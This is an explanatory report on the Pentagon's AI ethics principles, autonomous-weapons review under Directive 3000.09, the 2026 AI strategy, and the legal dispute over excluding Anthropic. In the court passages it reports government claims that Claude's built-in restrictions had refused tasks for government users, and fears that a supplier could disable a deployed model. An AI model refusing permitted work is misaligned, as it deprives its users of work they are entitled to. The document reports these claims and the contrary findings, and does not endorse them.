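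The survey doesn't disprove the promise, because a system could satisfy the principles even if its formal requirements never mentioned the tenets. But it is hard to see how DoD could have known the promise was true. The CDAO didn't have a complete list of the department's AI, so it couldn't have checked every system. The governable principle also calls for the ability to detect unintended consequences, which is difficult if nobody monitors a system's outputs.

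### Training

DoD's first training program on the principles was a small pilot for "Responsible AI Champions" that finished in July 2020. Alka Patel, who led JAIC's ethics work, ran it. Fifteen employees from different parts of JAIC spent nine weeks on case studies and discussions about how the principles applied to their jobs, and were then supposed to teach their colleagues. JAIC (2020) called the pilot a success, citing very positive feedback from participants, and planned to expand it across DoD. That feedback doesn't show whether participants built or bought AI differently afterward.

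By September 2022 JAIC had also piloted AI courses for different kinds of staff, including data scientists, acquisition professionals, generals and admirals. DoD's AI education strategy called for Responsible AI training for each role. The CDAO described pilots that varied in breadth and depth but gave no attendance figures. Even with those figures, DoD would have struggled to calculate what share of the relevant staff it had trained, because it hadn't identified its AI workforce.

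### GAO's recommendations and DoD's response

In October 2026, GAO recommended that DoD have the CDAO issue a charter for the Working Council and address the Responsible AI Division's workforce needs. It also suggested that Congress consider ordering DoD to carry out the earlier recommendations on collaboration and the AI workforce, which were still open in May 2026.

DoD agreed with both new recommendations in an email. Its agreement doesn't ensure action, since it also agreed in 2022 to define roles for collaboration and still hasn't done so. A GAO representative told NPR that DoD had implemented neither of the new recommendations by October 22, only eight days after the report came out. The Pentagon did not answer NPR's question about when it would implement them.

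The CDAO could write a charter quickly and easily. Staffing will be harder, because the office has to find people and money during a reorganization. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has also shown little patience for this kind of process. In a January 2026 speech, he called it unacceptable that DoD ran on "staffing and committee cycles measured in months and years."

The renamed Super Intelligence Office is now responsible for both changes and has moved its public resources to a new website, according to Newsroom America. In late November, Vincent reported that experts were urging the office to tell the public more about itself, as the CDAO used to do.

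## What limits do the principles place on weapons and commercial AI models?

The AI Ethical Principles don't ban any weapon, and they don't give companies that sell AI to the military a say in how DoD uses it. Directive 3000.09, DoD's policy on autonomy in weapon systems, sets more specific limits on weapons. For commercial models, DoD has relied on existing law, its own testing and, until recently, suppliers' usage policies. In 2026 the Trump administration set out to remove the suppliers' limits and ordered an update of the directive.

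### Who reviews an autonomous weapon?

DoD issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon, such as many homing missiles, engages only the targets or groups of targets that an operator has selected.

Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment in the second. They consider, among other things, whether the weapon will stay within the time and area its commander intended, and whether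 testers tried it in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. Military lawyers separately check that the weapon is lawful. If the military need is urgent, the Deputy Secretary can waive the senior officials' review but not the legal review.

The main exemption is for supervised systems that protect bases and crewed ships or vehicles from incoming fire, because an operator may not have time to approve each shot. The 2023 revision extended this exemption to the defense of uncrewed craft.

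The revision also required weapons that use AI to comply with the AI Ethical Principles and the Pathway. This gives the principles more force in weapons programs than in most other projects, where teams apply them through a voluntary toolkit. The revision also created a working group to advise the three officials. The CDAO is a member, but its role is only advisory, and the Responsible AI Division has no vote.

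The directive's best-known requirement is that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The United States told a United Nations meeting in 2018 that the phrase refers to broader human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon. A person doesn't have to approve each strike. For example, a commander might send a drone to search an empty stretch of coast for one type of radar for 30 minutes. The drone could destroy a radar without anyone confirming the target, and the commander could still have exercised appropriate judgment by choosing the weapon, the place, the time and the kind of target. The same choice might not be enough over a city. The directive leaves that assessment to the people who review and use the weapon.

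Officials sometimes describe a stricter rule than the directive sets. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a DoD official said that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and linked this position to the directive. The official may have been describing current practice or using "in the loop" loosely. The directive's 2023 text does not guarantee this, so DoD could change the practice without changing the directive.

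### What Replicator shows about the reviews

In August 2023 Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of relatively cheap autonomous systems within two years to offset China's larger forces. She promised to follow DoD's ethical approach to AI. DoD later named some of the systems and kept others classified. The named systems include the Switchblade 600, a small drone that carries a warhead into its target.

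It did not say which of them, if any, had gone through the senior review. When the Associated Press asked in November 2023 whether DoD was formally assessing any fully autonomous lethal weapon, a spokeswoman wouldn't say. A drone might not need the review because an operator picks its targets, or the three officials might have approved it, or the Deputy Secretary might have waived the review. The public can read the criteria but can't learn how many weapons have passed, failed or skipped the review.

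The defense authorization act for fiscal 2025 requires DoD to report to Congress every year on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The officials who review these weapons may soon have more work. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026, and two months later an internal memo set near-term deadlines for firming up the plan, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

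### Similar norms abroad

The United States has promoted similar ideas to other countries. JAIC started the AI Partnership for Defense in September 2020 so that officials from 13 countries, including the United States, could compare their approaches to military AI. In 2023 the State Department launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which more than 50 countries have endorsed. It calls for legal reviews, senior oversight of high-consequence uses, testing throughout a system's life, and the ability to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

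Neither arrangement is legally binding, and neither includes inspectors to check what a country has done. China and Russia have not endorsed the declaration. It may still help allies agree on testing before they fight alongside each other, but it can't stop a government from fielding a weapon.

### Frontier models and the January 2026 strategy

In July 2025, the CDAO announced agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to adapt their most advanced models to military work. That December, DoD opened GenAI.mil, a website that gives its staff access to commercial models, starting with Google's Gemini.

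Hegseth made the site one of seven priority projects in his AI strategy memo to senior leaders and commanders on January 9, 2026 (Department of War, 2026). The memo set a goal of giving three million military and civilian personnel access to leading models at all classification levels. Hegseth also wanted new models in use within 30 days of their public release. He wrote that "speed wins" and considered moving too slowly a greater danger than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that doesn't behave quite as intended.

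Hegseth redefined "Responsible AI" in a section of the memo titled "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". He ruled out models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers, and models whose usage policies might limit lawful military applications. He gave the CDAO 90 days to set benchmarks for objectivity, and the under secretary for acquisition 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every DoD contract for AI services.

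The 2020 principles are commitments about DoD's own conduct, while both new requirements apply mainly to suppliers. The new concern about bias is also narrower than the equitable principle, which would cover a model that passes a test for political neutrality but mistakes one country's fuel trucks for missile launchers.

An "any lawful use" clause doesn't oblige DoD to use a model for everything the law allows. Program managers can still test a model for one task and forbid its use for others. But under the clause, DoD alone decides which uses are too risky. The memo also made internal checks easier to skip. Hegseth listed testing and certification among the areas where DoD should remove "blockers", and he created a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. The principles and Directive 3000.09 are department policy rather than statute, and the memo doesn't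 expressly exempt them from the board's waivers.

### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic was already a major supplier when the strategy came out. Defense and intelligence agencies had used its Claude models since 2024. Its policy for DoD work allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In talks about GenAI.mil in fall 2025, DoD asked the company to accept all lawful uses. Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

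Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told DoD that Claude couldn't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake could cause. The company also believed that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Amodei offered to help DoD move to another supplier if the department couldn't accept Anthropic's limits.

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", and gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to agree. Otherwise, he said, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, or DoD might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide its services without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, with a six-month phase-out for DoD and some others, and Hegseth barred military contractors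 from any commercial activity with the company. OpenAI announced its own deal with DoD within hours.

The government's case rests on control. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter its model during a military operation, and that DoD would be relying on a "black box" from a hostile company. He said that Anthropic's leaders had wanted DoD to call them in real time for exceptions to their limits, and that an executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, made a similar argument from outside government: a company may criticize the government or decline its business, but DoD faces operational uncertainty if a critical supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. (Thayer also filed a brief on DoD's side.)

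Anthropic sued in two courts because DoD had used two different statutes, and the courts reached opposite results. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on most of its claims on August 27. She found it undisputed that Anthropic can't access, change or shut down a model once DoD has deployed it. Amodei had told DoD before the ban that the company did not object to the operation in question. Lin also noted that on March 4, a day after Hegseth formally designated the company a risk, Michael wrote to Amodei that "we are very close here" on a contract. She concluded that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism, although DoD was free to choose another supplier.

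On September 25 the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for DoD in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from performing tasks for government users. The disagreement about the overseas operation had left DoD unsure whether Claude would work as needed. He found that DoD had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not to punish it for its views on regulation.

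The conflict arises partly because the statutes differ. The one in the California case concerns sabotage or subversion by an "adversary", while the one in the Washington case covers "any person" who might manipulate a product. The judges also focused on different risks. Lin looked mostly at whether Anthropic could interfere after delivery, while Katsas gave more weight to what the company trains into the model beforehand. Both concerns are reasonable, but the evidence for the second is weaker than it may seem. One known set of refusals involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian health agency using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Lin found that, outside the negotiations over its limits, Anthropic had received only positive feedback from government customers about Claude's performance.

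The Washington ruling leaves Claude excluded from DoD's supply chain. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the petition was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The company argues that the ruling exposes American firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. Morse (2026) expected the full court to take the case because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

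### From NSM-25 to NSPM-11

Until June 2026, DoD also had to follow National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), which President Biden signed in October 2024. Its accompanying framework banned some uses of AI, such as removing human involvement from a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. For other "high-impact" uses, agencies had to assess the risks, test the system, train its operators, monitor it in service and keep an annual inventory of those uses. The framework was more specific than the five principles, though an agency's chief AI officer could waive some of these steps.

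Trump rescinded NSM-25 and its associated guidance on June 5. Its replacement, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), requires agencies to make sure no company can disable, degrade or block an AI system the military depends on. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, with exceptions of up to a year. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) interprets this as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

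The new memorandum still leaves the government with some duties. AI has to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and commanders remain accountable for protecting civil liberties. Trump ordered a new governance policy for national security systems within 90 days and standard testing methods within 120. The nonprofit Electronic Privacy Information Center's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) calls the assurances on rights "lip service". How much protection has been lost depends partly on the new policy and a classified annex.

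Trump also gave DoD 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and told it to review the directive every year. The 90-day deadline passed on September 3, and DoD does not appear to have published an updated version by early December. It could have revised the directive without making the changes public, since the law requires it to notify Congress of changes but not to announce them.

The five principles still appear to be in force. Neither the January strategy nor NSPM-11 mentions or rescinds them. DoD also agreed to GAO's October recommendations, which would make little sense if it had abandoned the policy. The 2023 directive still applies the principles to AI-enabled weapons, unless DoD has replaced it. But Hegseth told the CDAO to bring all existing AI guidance into line with his strategy, so the instructions for applying the principles could change even if the principles stay the same.

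### Are the limits strong enough?

Many critics first object that "appropriate" judgment can mean almost anything. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, pointed out that people can't agree on what counts as an autonomous weapon. Defenders of flexible wording reply that a precise rule would soon be out of date. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision as a Pentagon official, told NOTUS that his team wrote it to adapt to new technologies. The law of war also applies to every weapon, whatever the directive calls it. That law requires commanders to distinguish soldiers from civilians, but it doesn't set an acceptable error rate for testers, so the vague terms still leave a gap.

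DoD also polices itself. The under secretary for research and engineering approves autonomous weapons for development, oversees the CDAO and runs the board that waives requirements. Horowitz was not very worried about the coming update because he trusts the military to prioritize reliability in the weapons it deploys. Commanders have good reason to reject a drone that misses its target or attacks their own troops. They may be slower to notice when a system that works well for them occasionally kills civilians by mistake, and independent testing is most useful for finding these errors. Hegseth cut the staff of DoD's operational testing office by about half in May 2025.

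Secrecy has a stronger justification, because details of a weapon's failures would help an enemy defeat it. But DoD could publish the number of reviews, approvals and waivers each year without describing any weapon.

The Responsible AI Division can't stop a program, but DoD points to other checks. The three reviewing officials can reject a weapon, lawyers can find it unlawful, and the chain of command is responsible for how troops use it. These checks work better for weapons than for software that helps people choose targets. The senior review of autonomous weapons doesn't apply when a language model suggests a target and an officer approves it. NOTUS reported that this kind of use came under scrutiny after American forces mistakenly struck a girls' school in Minab, Iran, reportedly because of outdated data. Its report doesn't establish that AI chose the target, but the case shows that human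 approval is a weak safeguard when the approver and the software rely on the same bad information.

Hegseth's main reply to all these criticisms is that a rival that adopts AI faster could win battles and kill Americans while DoD is still testing. That is a serious argument for shortening reviews that add little, but a weaker one for skipping tests, because a system that fails in combat also gets people killed, and troops who stop trusting it will stop using it.

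Congress may settle some of this. A Senate defense bill would forbid the military from using AI to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon, or to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment". It would also write some of the directive's testing rules into law and require DoD to report incidents involving autonomous weapons. Horowitz supports legislation to keep humans central to decisions about force. NOTUS noted, however, that the bill doesn't specify what human judgment would involve.
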